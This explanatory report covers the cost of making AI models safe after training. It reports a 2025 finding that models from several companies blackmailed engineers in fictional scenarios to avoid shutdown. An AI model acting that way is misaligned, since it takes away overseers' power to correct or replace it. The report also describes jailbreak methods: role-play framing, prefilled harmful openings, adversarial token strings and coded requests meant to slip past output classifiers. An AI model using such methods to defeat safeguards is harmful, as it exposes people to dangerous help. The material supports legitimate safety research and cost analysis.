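# The cost of making AI models safe after training: red-teaming, patching and audits

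## How models are trained, tested and patched, and what each step costs

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, fragment by fragment, what comes next. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build these models in two stages. They first train a model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse requests for harmful help. Neither stage guarantees good behaviour, so developers attack their own models, repair the faults they find and test again, both before and after release. This work requires staff time and computing power, and sometimes means losing sales. Developers mostly keep these costs private, and whether they are high also depends on what they are compared with.

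### From web text to a released model

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model receives the start of a passage and predicts the next fragment. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters (billions of internal numbers) to make the correct fragment slightly more likely. After enough rounds, the model can continue a recipe, a legal brief or instructions for making a poison, because the training data included all of these and the training objective rewards good prediction of any of them.

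Post-training is all the training after pretraining that shapes how a model behaves. Typically, people write or approve sample answers for the model to imitate. Annotators then compare the model's answers, and further training shifts it towards the kind they prefer. Models learn to refuse harmful requests at this stage. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that developers should attend to human concerns at every stage, not "only during a cursory post-training stage". Doing so can affect cost, because faults prevented by better data need no repair later.

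Refusal training is one example of a safeguard, a measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Other safeguards are added around the model. The most common is a classifier, which checks requests or answers and flags the harmful ones. A classifier can be a separate, usually smaller model or a simple probe of the main model's internal signals.

The next step is red-teaming, which means attacking a model on purpose to find faults before others do. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from Britain's online safety regulator, divides an exercise into four steps: assemble a team and set its objectives, write attacks and enter them into the model, analyse the outputs, and act on the findings. The attackers look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Some jailbreaks cast the model as a character in a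 play. Others tell it not to use any words of refusal, or put the real question after a long invented dialogue in which an assistant answers a series of harmful questions. A universal jailbreak is a single jailbreak that can be reused and works on most harmful requests in a subject area. Researchers set different thresholds for "most", so a claim to have found a universal jailbreak means little unless it states the threshold used.

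The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that obtain the harmful result. Even a low rate can matter because an attacker can try again. At a rate of 1%, a hundred independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The rate also depends on who wrote the attacks, so Ofcom warns that the results of separate exercises are hard to compare. A model may do well on ordinary requests and still fail on inputs that an attacker has altered, a tendency known as brittleness.

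A patch is a repair made after a fault is found. The developer may retrain the model on new examples, remove harmful material from the training data, or leave the model unchanged and filter its inputs or outputs. Experts told Ofcom that firms can find it difficult to add new safeguards after a red-teaming exercise, and that some, eager to launch, skip this step.

Re-testing has to cover the original attack, close variants that may still get through, and anything else the patch may have damaged. The most common damage is over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests because they look harmful. One developer told Ofcom that classifiers had mistaken pictures of belly buttons for sexual content, and had flagged adults holding alcoholic drinks when they were meant to flag children holding them.

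Developers keep monitoring a model after release, and new faults start the cycle again. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on figures that Anthropic published in September, the company's automatic monitors covered more than a billion decisions by AI agents in August and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system examines finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer check, of which about 50 reach a human reviewer.

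Monitoring and patching depend on the developer still controlling the model. Anyone can download and retrain the internal parameters of an open-weight model. A later patch does not reach copies that people have already downloaded, and they can remove the safeguards from those copies.

An audit is a structured check of a model or company against stated claims or standards, by people who did not build the model. Auditors may test a model shortly before release, examine it once it is on sale, or work inside the company for months. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic commits to the last of these arrangements, embedding evaluators from several organisations with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. An audit cycle is one round of testing, reporting, repair and re-testing. Auditors working outside the company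 usually reach the model through its developer's paid interface and price their computing in API credits, which are prepaid use of that interface.

### What has to be paid for

Ofcom lists four costs of finding faults in a model: internal staff (engineers, lawyers, managers, safety specialists), outside testers, the computing that runs the attacks, and research into the harm under study. Automation replaces some of the labour with computing. A language model can turn a few dozen handwritten attacks into thousands of variants, and classifiers can grade the answers. The classifiers make mistakes, but so do tired human reviewers; one of Ofcom's interviewees put a reviewer's "saturation point" at about 20 hours of content. Video and audio cost more to test than text because each output takes longer to review.

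The cost of repairing a model varies widely. Adding a phrase to a blocklist takes minutes, while a new round of post-training requires specialists, data and computing power, and the developer must then repeat tests that the previous version had already passed. Ofcom advises assessing a model again after every major change, so a developer that follows this advice pays for testing again after each major repair.

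Other costs begin only when people use the model. A classifier that checks every request uses computing power even on the overwhelming majority that are harmless. Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers are the best-documented case. The harm from over-refusal (rejecting harmless requests) also grows with use, as the developer loses sales and users go without answers.

Finally, delaying a release can cost a developer sales. Ofcom reports that companies have periodically postponed or restricted releases after red-teaming. It gives the example of Voice Engine, a synthetic speech generator that OpenAI held to a limited release after small-scale tests showed a high risk of misuse.

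Researchers use the term "safety tax" for the loss of usefulness, extra computing or added complexity that a safety measure causes, compared with the same model without it. Post-training makes a model useful as well as cautious, and developers would pay for most of it even without safety concerns. The safety tax therefore includes only the part of post-training done for safety, such as refusal training.

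### A formula, with invented figures

These costs fit into one line:

total cost = n × (find + repair + re-test) + running overhead × volume of use + delay

Here n is the number of cycles, running overhead is the average cost that safeguards add to a request, including the cost of over-refusal, and volume is the number of requests over the model's life.

The model and all figures in this example are invented. The developer runs five cycles of testing and repair before release. In each cycle, finding faults costs $300,000, repairing them $100,000 and re-testing $100,000, so five cycles cost $2.5 million. Each answered request earns one cent of profit. The safeguards cost 0.1 cents per request, with 0.09 cents going to computing and 0.01 cents lost because the model wrongly refuses one harmless request in a hundred. The model is on sale for 300 days. Safety work delays the launch by ten days,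 and the developer never recovers the profit from those days.

| | Small service, 100,000 requests a day | Large service, 1 billion requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| Requests over 300 days | 30 million | 300 billion |
| Profit before safety costs | $300,000 | $3 billion |
| Five cycles | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Running overhead | $30,000 | $300 million |
| Delay | $10,000 | $100 million |
| Total safety cost | $2.54 million | $402.5 million |

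The cycles make up 98% of the small service's bill, which is more than eight times its profit. The large service pays about 160 times as much in total, but this takes only about 13% of its profit, and the cycles make up less than 1% of its bill. Running overhead overtakes the cost of the cycles at 2.5 billion requests, or a little over eight million a day.

The two developers should therefore save money in opposite ways. Running fifty cycles instead of five would cost the large service another $22.5 million, but it would save $135 million if the extra testing let it halve the computing its classifiers use. Fifty cycles would be ruinous for the small service, which should instead buy a model that somebody else has already tested and check only the risks specific to its own users.

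In the example, the cost of delay grows with volume at the same rate as the overhead, so it stays at a third of the overhead however many customers there are. A thirty-day delay would cost as much as the safeguards do over the model's whole life. A real developer usually still has an older model on sale, so a delay costs it only the difference between what the old model earns and what the new one would have earned.

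The formula assumes that every cycle costs the same, but costs could rise or fall. Ofcom expects them to fall as a team gains experience. They could rise because the first cycles are likely to catch the easy faults, leaving the team to search longer for each one that remains. There is also no natural last cycle, because attackers keep inventing techniques after release. Patching a fault after release doesn't delay the launch, but attackers can exploit the fault until the patch arrives.

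### What the public figures show

The $300,000 for finding faults is invented, but it is not far from what real exercises of modest size cost. Ofcom estimated the cost of a fictional case in which a social media service tests a chatbot for content that promotes eating disorders. The team writes attacks by hand, uses a language model to multiply them into 10,000, and grades the answers with classifiers. The work takes 143 person-days, including 50 for ten technologists to run the attacks for a week. Ofcom left out computing costs, which it thought immaterial for most services, and repairs, because their cost depends on what the testers find. At eight hours a day and $100 an hour, 143 person-days come to about $114,000.

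OpenAI apparently paid $100 an hour to the outside experts who tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023. Ofcom reports that 50 experts worked 10 to 40 hours each, which implies a total between $50,000 and $200,000. In an earlier exercise, Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers $15 to $20 an hour and collected nearly 40,000 attacks over eight months. Meta used 350 people to test Llama 2, about 20 of them from an internal team. These pay rates are old, and a specialist in virology or network intrusion may well charge more in 2026. Even at ten times the old rate, OpenAI would have paid GPT-4's outside testers no more than $2 million in total.

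Spending on computing has grown much faster. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, a brief from the research group Epoch AI, the analyst Josh You put Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. That total covers the whole company, including computing that serves customers. The cost of a single frontier training run is harder to establish. *Private Company Research Note*, an anonymous compilation, gives a figure of $4.1 billion for Anthropic's training in 2025, which it attributes to leaked internal documents. Because this evidence is second-hand and covers a year's training rather than one model, it is only a rough indication that training budgets run to billions.

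Anthropic measured its computing use during the week of July 13 to 20, 2026, and found that about 6% of the computing for AI research and development went to safety research, IT之家 reported. For the research and development that AI itself carries out, the share was about 12%. The company calls these estimates conservative. They exclude work that improves both safety and ability, as well as the computing for safety classifiers, which Anthropic counts separately. Anthropic also says that safety research usually needs less computing than frontier training, so the share of computing is a poor guide to the share of effort.

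The two disclosures give a rough upper limit in dollars. If the whole $10 billion of that quarter had gone to research and development, and if the July week was typical, 6% would be $600 million. The true figure must be lower, perhaps much lower, because much of the computing serves customers. It also differs from the cost of the patching cycle, because safety research includes long-term studies that repair no particular model, and the 6% excludes the classifiers, which are part of the running overhead.

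Developers do not publish most of the figures needed to calculate these costs. Ofcom found in 2024 that no firm disclosed the full operating cost of a red-teaming exercise, and firms do not appear to have disclosed more since. No developer is known to publish what it spends on repairing and re-testing one model, how many cycles a model goes through, what a delay cost, or its total safety budget in dollars.

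*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a scheme that would fill part of the gap. Each company would log every job on its chips by type and hours of chip time, then publish the share of time each type used. The sample log labels monitoring separately. Because the scheme is meant to verify a slowdown in AI development, its most important distinction is between research that makes models more capable and everything else. Dean and Larsen concede that companies could game the basic version, and they propose further checks that would hold the error to about 6%. Such a log would show the cost of computing for safeguards, but not the cost of salaries, lost sales or delay.

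### What to measure the cost against

The human part of red-teaming costs very little compared with training. The high estimate for GPT-4's outside testers is $200,000, about 0.005% of the $4.1 billion that the anonymous note reports for Anthropic's training in 2025. The figures come from different companies and years, but adjusting for that could not plausibly close so large a gap. The comparison does make safety work look less expensive than it is, because it sets a single safety expense against all training spending.

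Revenue is a better measure of what a company can afford. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic took in $16,956 million in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, $200,000 is less than two minutes' revenue, and the $600 million ceiling for safety research would be about 3.5% of that quarter's revenue. Profit and loss are more misleading. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that the company's net loss for the first half of the year was $80.7 billion, which would make any safety budget look negligible. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the loss to an accounting revaluation of notes as the company's stock rose, and estimates that the business generated $3.9 billion of cash in the same months.

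Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. It gave as one main reason $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments, which, as Rijo quotes the company, "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts. A developer in that position pays the higher short-term price for any extra computing, whatever its average price. If classifiers use chips that would otherwise serve customers, their real running cost is either the short-term price of replacing that capacity or the lost sales.

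A company may be able to spend more on safety than it is willing to. Anthropic's legal form gives it some room to accept lower profits for the sake of safety. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share offering, describes a public benefit corporation that must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. Mowshowitz nevertheless reads the document as playing down the company's willingness to accept real costs for safety. Because a prospectus is written to attract investors, this is weak evidence about what the company will do, but it does suggest which costs management expects investors to dislike.

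A non-profit evaluator such as METR has to weigh the cost of an investigation against its own means, not the developer's training budget or revenue. Whether the investigation happens can depend on an amount that a developer earns in a few minutes. Outside auditors also need permission. Ofcom notes that some developers prohibit outside red-teaming, so an independent tester with a paid account risks suspension or even legal action. A developer can provide permission and API credits at little expense, but an auditor without them may be unable to start.

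Avoided harm is the measure that matters most to everyone except the developer, and it is the hardest to quantify. Safety work is worthwhile for society when the harm multiplied by the reduction in its probability exceeds the cost. The large service in the invented example spends $402.5 million. For a catastrophe costing $100 billion, that spending would be worthwhile once it lowered the chance of the catastrophe by about 0.4 percentage points. The developer would bear the whole cost but, unless the law made it liable, only a fraction of the loss, so it has a reason to stop spending sooner than the public would want.

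The amount a firm spends on safeguards does not show how much they reduce the probability of harmful output. Ofcom cites a 2023 exercise by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, which tested OpenAI's and Google's chatbots after both firms had reportedly strengthened their safeguards. Five months after those announcements, the chatbots still produced false narratives at the same rate. By that one measure, the firms' spending on safeguards had not benefited the public.

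## Why safety training leaves harmful abilities in place

Spending on safeguards can achieve little because post-training seldom removes what a model learned in pretraining. It mostly changes which inputs produce harmful text. A patch therefore covers inputs similar to those its developers trained on, and an attacker who finds a different kind of input may get the old behaviour back. The clearest experiments date from 2024 and used models that were small by that year's standards. Work from 2025 and 2026 supports their main finding but also gives some reason to think better training can be more effective.

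### Refusals that rest on the first few words

A model writes its answer one fragment of text, or token, at a time, and each token depends on those before it. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested how much of a model's safety depends on the opening tokens. The study used two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, each in a base version that had only been pretrained and a chat version that had also been trained to refuse. GPT-4 judged the models' answers to 330 harmful requests.

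The chat version of Llama 2 began its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The base version, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When researchers made its answers begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", that rate fell to 2.1%. The same change lowered the rate for Gemma's base version, which also had no safety training, from 85.4% to 1.0%. In ordinary text, people who begin by declining rarely go on to give the instructions, and the models had learned that pattern. A developer can therefore make a model look safe just by making a few opening words more likely.

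To find out whether real safety training takes this shortcut, Qi and colleagues collected a harmful answer to each request and fed it, token by token, to the base and chat versions of a model. At each position, they compared the two versions' next-token probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all possible tokens of p × log(p/q), where p is the chat version's probability and q is the base version's. The divergence is zero when the two versions agree completely. It was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that, so once a harmful answer was under way, the chat version continued it much as the base version would have.

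The probability of a whole harmful answer is a product:

P(answer) = P(first token) × P(rest, given the first token)

Training can bring the chance of a complete harmful answer close to zero just by making the model unlikely to start one. In the extreme case, the model would never start a harmful answer but would always finish one that somebody else had started. Llama 2's chat version was partway to that extreme. When researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it went on to give harmful help in 42.1% of cases.

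Ordinary training data does little to teach a model to stop once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write sample answers don't write ones that begin to help with a crime and then stop. Later in training, annotators compare the model's own answers, but a model that already refuses from the first word almost never produces a half-finished harmful answer for them to mark down.

Qi and colleagues wrote the missing examples themselves. They made 256 in which a harmful answer breaks off into a refusal, mixed them with ordinary requests, and trained the chat version a little further. They then compared attack success rates before and after:

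| Attack on Llama 2's chat version | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| String of tokens, found by computer search, added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Repeated sampling under varied settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

This repair was cheap, and it only slightly reduced the model's performance on ordinary requests, where its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The new examples almost eliminated the attack they imitated, but the computer-generated strings still worked about half as often as before.

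Later work shows that the depth of safety training depends on the method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a standard form of preference training with one that works through the examples in stages, measuring how strongly each suppresses every token of an unsafe answer. Between positions 20 and 100, the average over three models was 3.3 with standard training and 9.0 with staged training. Standard training therefore has some effect that far into an answer, but a developer who uses it misses a good deal of the protection that staged training would provide.

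Evidence also suggests that a model's internal signals still indicate harm after the model has failed to refuse. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), these signals separated harmful from harmless answers more clearly as the text grew longer. They were weak at the tokens of the answer itself but became easy to read when the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn partway through the answer. A developer that runs its own model could use these signals to stop a harmful answer midway.

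### A small dataset against a vast one

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general explanation that starts from data compression. A program that predicts text well can also compress it. A token that the model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and one with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. Training a model to predict text is therefore equivalent to training it to use as few bits as possible. Because the model's capacity is limited, it saves the most bits by fitting the largest dataset best.

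A theorem by Ji and colleagues concerns three datasets, a very large one for pretraining, a much smaller one for safety training, and a tiny later one that pulls the model in another direction. As the third dataset grows, the model fits both of the others less well, but its fit to the safety data worsens faster, by a factor of roughly the pretraining dataset's size divided by the safety dataset's size. If there is 10,000 times as much pretraining text as safety text, the fit to the safety data worsens on the order of 10,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues liken the pretraining and safety datasets to a stiff spring and a weak spring joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weak one much further.

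The factor k should not be taken literally, because the proof treats the model as if it had learned all three datasets together, with each dataset's influence depending only on its size. Developers actually train in sequence, and the last stage has far more influence than its share of the text, or post-training would hardly work. The proof also assumes that the probabilities in each dataset follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few items account for most of the total. Ji and colleagues call this assumption the main weakness of their theory.

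Their experiments test the general claim more directly. In one, they saved three versions of a model during post-training, then trained earlier versions on the answers of later ones and later versions on the answers of earlier ones. Training later versions on earlier answers gave a lower training loss (the model's average prediction error) in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. On the safety data the gaps were mostly small. For the smaller Llama 2 model, for example, the loss was 0.273 in this backward direction and 0.281 in the forward direction. The two directions used different target texts, and an earlier model's answers may be easier to predict, so this is only modest evidence that the model tends to revert towards its pretrained state.

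A second experiment is more relevant to cost. The researchers trained copies of a model on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on a smaller number of unsafe ones. The copies with the most safety training started out safest, but they deteriorated fastest and ended up less safe than the others. If this holds generally, a developer that pays for more examples of the same kind gets a model that behaves better at release, but the improvement is no more durable. Safety also fell more steeply at first in larger models and in models pretrained on more text. But the largest model in that comparison had seven billion parameters, and Ji and colleagues lacked the resources to follow the effect through a full course of pretraining and post-training.

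Even retraining on harmless data can make a model less safe. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2's chat version to summarise conversations, as a business customer might, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. When they repeated the training with a penalty for changing the probabilities of the first five tokens of each answer, the rate was 3.2%, and the summaries were almost as good. A company that sells retraining through its own interface can impose this penalty, but nobody can impose it on people who have downloaded an open-weight model, so the durability of safety training is a bigger problem for those models. Ji and colleagues consider cleaning the pretraining data effective but not cost-effective, and later experiments with filtered data tested that judgement.

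### A proof that some prompt will work

The experiments leave open the possibility that enough post-training would solve the problem. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that it cannot, if certain assumptions hold. They give every sentence a score from −1 to +1 for some behaviour, such as politeness. They then describe the model as a mixture of a badly behaved part, with weight α, and a well-behaved part, with weight 1 − α. Post-training makes α small. The proof needs three assumptions:

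- α is small but greater than zero.
- The bad part stays bad. Whatever the prompt, its average score is no higher than some negative number γ.
- The two parts stay distinguishable. In text drawn from the bad part, each new sentence is more probable under the bad part than under the good part, on average by a factor of at least e^β (strictly, the average logarithm of the ratio exceeds β).

For any small margin ε, some prompt then brings the average score of the model's next sentence below γ + ε. This prompt needs at most (1/β) × (ln 1/α + ln 1/ε + ln 4) sentences.

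The core of the proof is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating odds on new evidence:

1. Before any prompt, the odds of the bad part against the good part are α/(1 − α).
2. A prompt multiplies these odds by its probability under the bad part divided by its probability under the good part.
3. Each sentence typical of the bad part contributes a factor of about e^β, so n such sentences contribute about e^(βn).
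4. That factor grows exponentially, while the starting odds are fixed. With enough sentences the odds swing to the bad part, and the model continues almost exactly as the bad part would.

If α is one in a billion, β is 5 and ε is 0.1, the formula gives a prompt of about five sentences. Making the bad part a thousand times rarer adds only 1.4 sentences. Wolf and colleagues also show that if the developer generates n answers to each request and returns the best one, the prompt grows by (ln n)/β. With a hundred answers per request, the developer spends about a hundred times as much on computing to make the attacker write about one more sentence. Fixed instructions placed before every conversation work better, because the prompt length that guarantees a successful attack grows in proportion to the length of the instructions.

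These lengths are upper limits, so shorter prompts may also work. The value of 5 for β is the low end of the range of 5 to 20 that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Meta's Llama models. They tested the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, where the fitted values implied that about three sentences would be enough to make the model disagreeable, and it became disagreeable at about that length. Disagreeableness is very different from giving instructions for a weapon. They also found that β was about five times larger in the chat version than in the base version, and they conjecture that post-training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out.

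How much the theorem proves about real models depends mainly on its second and third assumptions, that one part of the model's probability distribution stays bad under every prompt and that this part never comes to resemble the other. These are much stronger assumptions than that the distribution can be split in two, which is always possible on paper. Nobody can extract such a part from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues trained a separate model to stand in for it. The theorem also concerns only a model's tendency to produce a kind of sentence, so it doesn't show that a prompt can recover a long technical procedure that was never in the training data.

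The theorem covers a model with fixed parameters that receives every prompt and whose answers always reach the user. Few commercial services work like that. A classifier can block the prompt or withhold the answer, whereas picking the best of n answers always returns one, even if all are harmful. A developer can also limit the length of prompts, suspend an account after suspicious requests, or retrain the model between attempts. The developer can't impose any of these defenses on an open-weight model running on an attacker's own machine. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) uses "limit" differently, to mean the best result that any training method could achieve with a given base model and a given way of scoring its answers. A model could reach that limit and still be open to the attacks in Wolf and colleagues' proof.

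### How the costs of attack and defence grow

The theorem doesn't apply to an outside filter, but attackers can try to fool the filter too. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) measured what it takes to fool a classifier and to harden one. They turned language models from two open-weight families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, with between 7.6 million and about 14 billion parameters, into classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam or choosing the more harmless of two answers. Their attacks added a short string of tokens to the end of the text. The strongest attack used the model's internal parameters to search for a string that worked. They defended the classifiers with adversarial training, a form of patching in which they attacked the current model, added the attacked examples to the training data, retrained the model and repeated the process.

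Increasing a model's size alone did not reliably protect it. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, one Pythia model was easier to fool than another one-fiftieth its size. Adversarial training was much more reliable. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%.

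The hardening also took little computing compared with pretraining. On the spam task, an attack that used a millionth of the pretraining computing on each message succeeded half the time. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of the pretraining computing, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. At those proportions, for a model that cost $1 billion to pretrain, the defence would cost $10,000 and the attack $1,000 per message. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody has shown that the proportions hold at that size.

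The outlook is worse when both sides keep adding computing power. Howe and colleagues calculated how much computing an attacker needs to keep succeeding 2% of the time as the defender does more adversarial training. At every model size, the attacker's computing grew more slowly than the defender's. To take an invented rate, if it grew as the square root, a defender who used 100 times as much computing would force the attacker to use only 10 times as much. Larger models needed fewer rounds of training to reach the same robustness but more computing in total. They also took more computing to attack, and the attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually require less computing than attack, but this depends on a trend continuing well beyond the models they tested.

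What the hardened classifiers failed to learn explains why patches stay narrow. The researchers had trained them against strings at the end of the text. When the string came 90% of the way through instead, the larger models kept most of their protection and the smaller ones kept less. When it came at the beginning, no model of any size was reliably protected. The attack method was the same and only the position had changed. (The test at the beginning of the text was expensive, so the researchers ran it only once.)

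Training against a strong attack also protected models against a weaker one that, like the strong attack, put its string at the end. Training on random strings gave the larger models little protection against the strong attack. A developer with a limited budget should therefore patch against the strongest attacks it can find, and vary where and how they appear, before collecting more examples of weak ones.

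Howe and colleagues studied one kind of defence, mostly on classifiers that choose between two labels. They note that other ways of generating the attacks for training would use less computing, which could shift the balance towards the defender. Their results for larger models don't necessarily contradict those of Ji and colleagues, who found that safety training wore off faster in larger models. Howe and colleagues' attacks changed only the model's input, while Ji and colleagues retrained the model. A larger model could well be easier to defend behind a company's interface and harder to keep safe once anyone can download it.

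### Whether training on principles reaches further

The same difficulty persists in current models and extends beyond jailbreaks. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, a December 3 statement about the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, Jack Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey says that efforts to shape the character of Claude, the company's model, have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a judgement, not an experimental result, and it supports the case for the team's own research, but it comes from someone inside a leading developer and is unflattering to the company's product. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning. Testers who rely on that reasoning may find it harder to notice where training has failed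 to carry over.

A narrow patch can also spoil the test that revealed the fault. In 2025 Anthropic found that models from several companies would blackmail engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, a research digest, training on similar scenarios, the obvious fix, suppressed the blackmail but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. A developer who patches a model this way loses a useful test, because a good score is no longer much evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

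Some researchers reply that developers should train models on principles rather than cases. In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, for example, training on the reasons for good behaviour carried over better than training on examples resembling the test. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) also suggests that post-training need not be narrow. It reports repairs for ten faults, including deception and sycophancy, and the best of these also worked on a benchmark left out of the training, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But all ten faults already had public benchmarks to train against, and a developer cannot repair an undiscovered fault that way.

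OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the effect of training a model on documents that showed either good or bad conduct during midtraining, the stage between pretraining and post-training. The bad documents made the model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but this effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. In more realistic tests, which used ordinary chats and agentic tasks, the choice of documents made little difference. OpenAI presents these as early results for one model and still hopes that other kinds of midtraining will do better. The results suggest that broad training can also be wasted if a later stage overrides it.

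Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a new situation. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, an essay on a web forum, gives the example of a program that learns to recognise forks. Most safety tests are like showing it a new fork of a familiar design from a familiar angle. A much harder test would be a wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a transparent table. The essay puts the step from training a chatbot to having it run the world in roughly the same class as this harder test, and recommends training on a wider range of situations from the start. That would presumably cost more than patching one fault, since somebody has to devise the situations and check the answers, but the cost would be spread over every fault it prevented.

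## Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers, 2025 to 2026

Because refusal training carries over unevenly, Anthropic has also guarded its strongest models since May 2025 with filters called Constitutional Classifiers. It has published how much computing successive versions use, how many requests they refuse and how much prize money was paid, which provides real figures for the running overhead in the cost formula. Nearly all these figures come from Anthropic, although outsiders did much of the attacking.

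### Written rules and two filters

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first version of the classifiers. The "constitution" is a written list of what they should block and allow. For chemical weapons, it forbids help with acquiring, producing or dispersing the most dangerous controlled chemicals. It permits related topics such as school chemistry, common medicines and the chemistry of cooking, so that the classifiers don't block text just because it mentions chemistry.

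The lists then become training data:

1. A language model without refusal training writes requests that fit each item on both lists, and answers to those requests.
2. Other models translate and paraphrase these examples, and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. A further model, working from descriptions of known techniques, invents new attacks.
4. Anthropic adds ordinary harmless requests and trains two classifiers on the whole collection.

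Because a model writes the examples, Anthropic can extend the classifiers to a new danger by editing the rules and generating a new set.

The input classifier checks the user's request, and the output classifier checks the answer as the main model produces it. After every token, the output classifier estimates the chance that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the service cuts the answer off. Users can therefore read an answer while the model is still writing it, but harmful text may appear before the cut. In a test on 10,000 attacks, the cut came too late in 1.17% of cases. The output classifier also checks only the answer, so an attacker might evade it by asking for a harmful answer in code. Anthropic therefore trained the input classifier to block requests that try to set up a code.

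### What attackers managed against the first versions

Anthropic put safety far ahead of usefulness in the prototype. Its classifiers were retrained copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model they guarded. Anthropic used HackerOne, a company that runs prize programmes for finding software faults, to invite 405 people to attack the prototype, and 183 took an active part. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours over two months (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417) trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give, and one jailbreak that worked on all ten questions would earn $15,000.

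None of the 113 reports met that standard. Anthropic paid $95,000, nearly all of it for partial successes. One report seemed to succeed, but only because a software fault let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Many of the highest-scoring reports exploited the grading more than the classifiers, for instance with answers so long that they included some of the expected details.

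On a random sample of the attackers' prompts, a model without refusal training gave harmful answers about 16% of the time. Refusal training lowered that only to 14%. Adding the input classifier lowered it to 2%, and using both classifiers lowered it to 0.5%. The starting rate was low probably because attackers had often changed a question so much that the answer was no longer harmful. The prototype was impractical, however, because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

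For a revised version, Sharma and colleagues retrained a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and greatly expanded the list of permitted topics. This version covered only chemical weapons, and they tested it with automated attacks, not human ones. The classifiers reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4% and added 23.7% to computing costs. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not a statistically significant increase.

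Anthropic then ran a public demonstration from February 3 to 10, 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post with the same title as the paper, reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 exchanges. Nobody cleared all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak, defined here as a method that draws detailed answers to all eight questions, and called another borderline. The four shared $55,000.

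Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, with an average of 50. They had two advantages: an automatic grader told them at once whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real criminal could learn only by trying the instructions, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. However, these classifiers were larger than the ones Anthropic later put into service and could refuse more harmless requests, so the commercial product may be easier to jailbreak than this result suggests.

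The two exercises paid out $150,000 for about 8,400 hours of attacks, or roughly $18 an hour, compared with the $100 an hour that OpenAI apparently paid GPT-4's testers. Prizes are cheaper because most participants win nothing, though the $18 excludes the cost of Anthropic's staff, HackerOne's fee and computing.

### Into service, and the price of a patch

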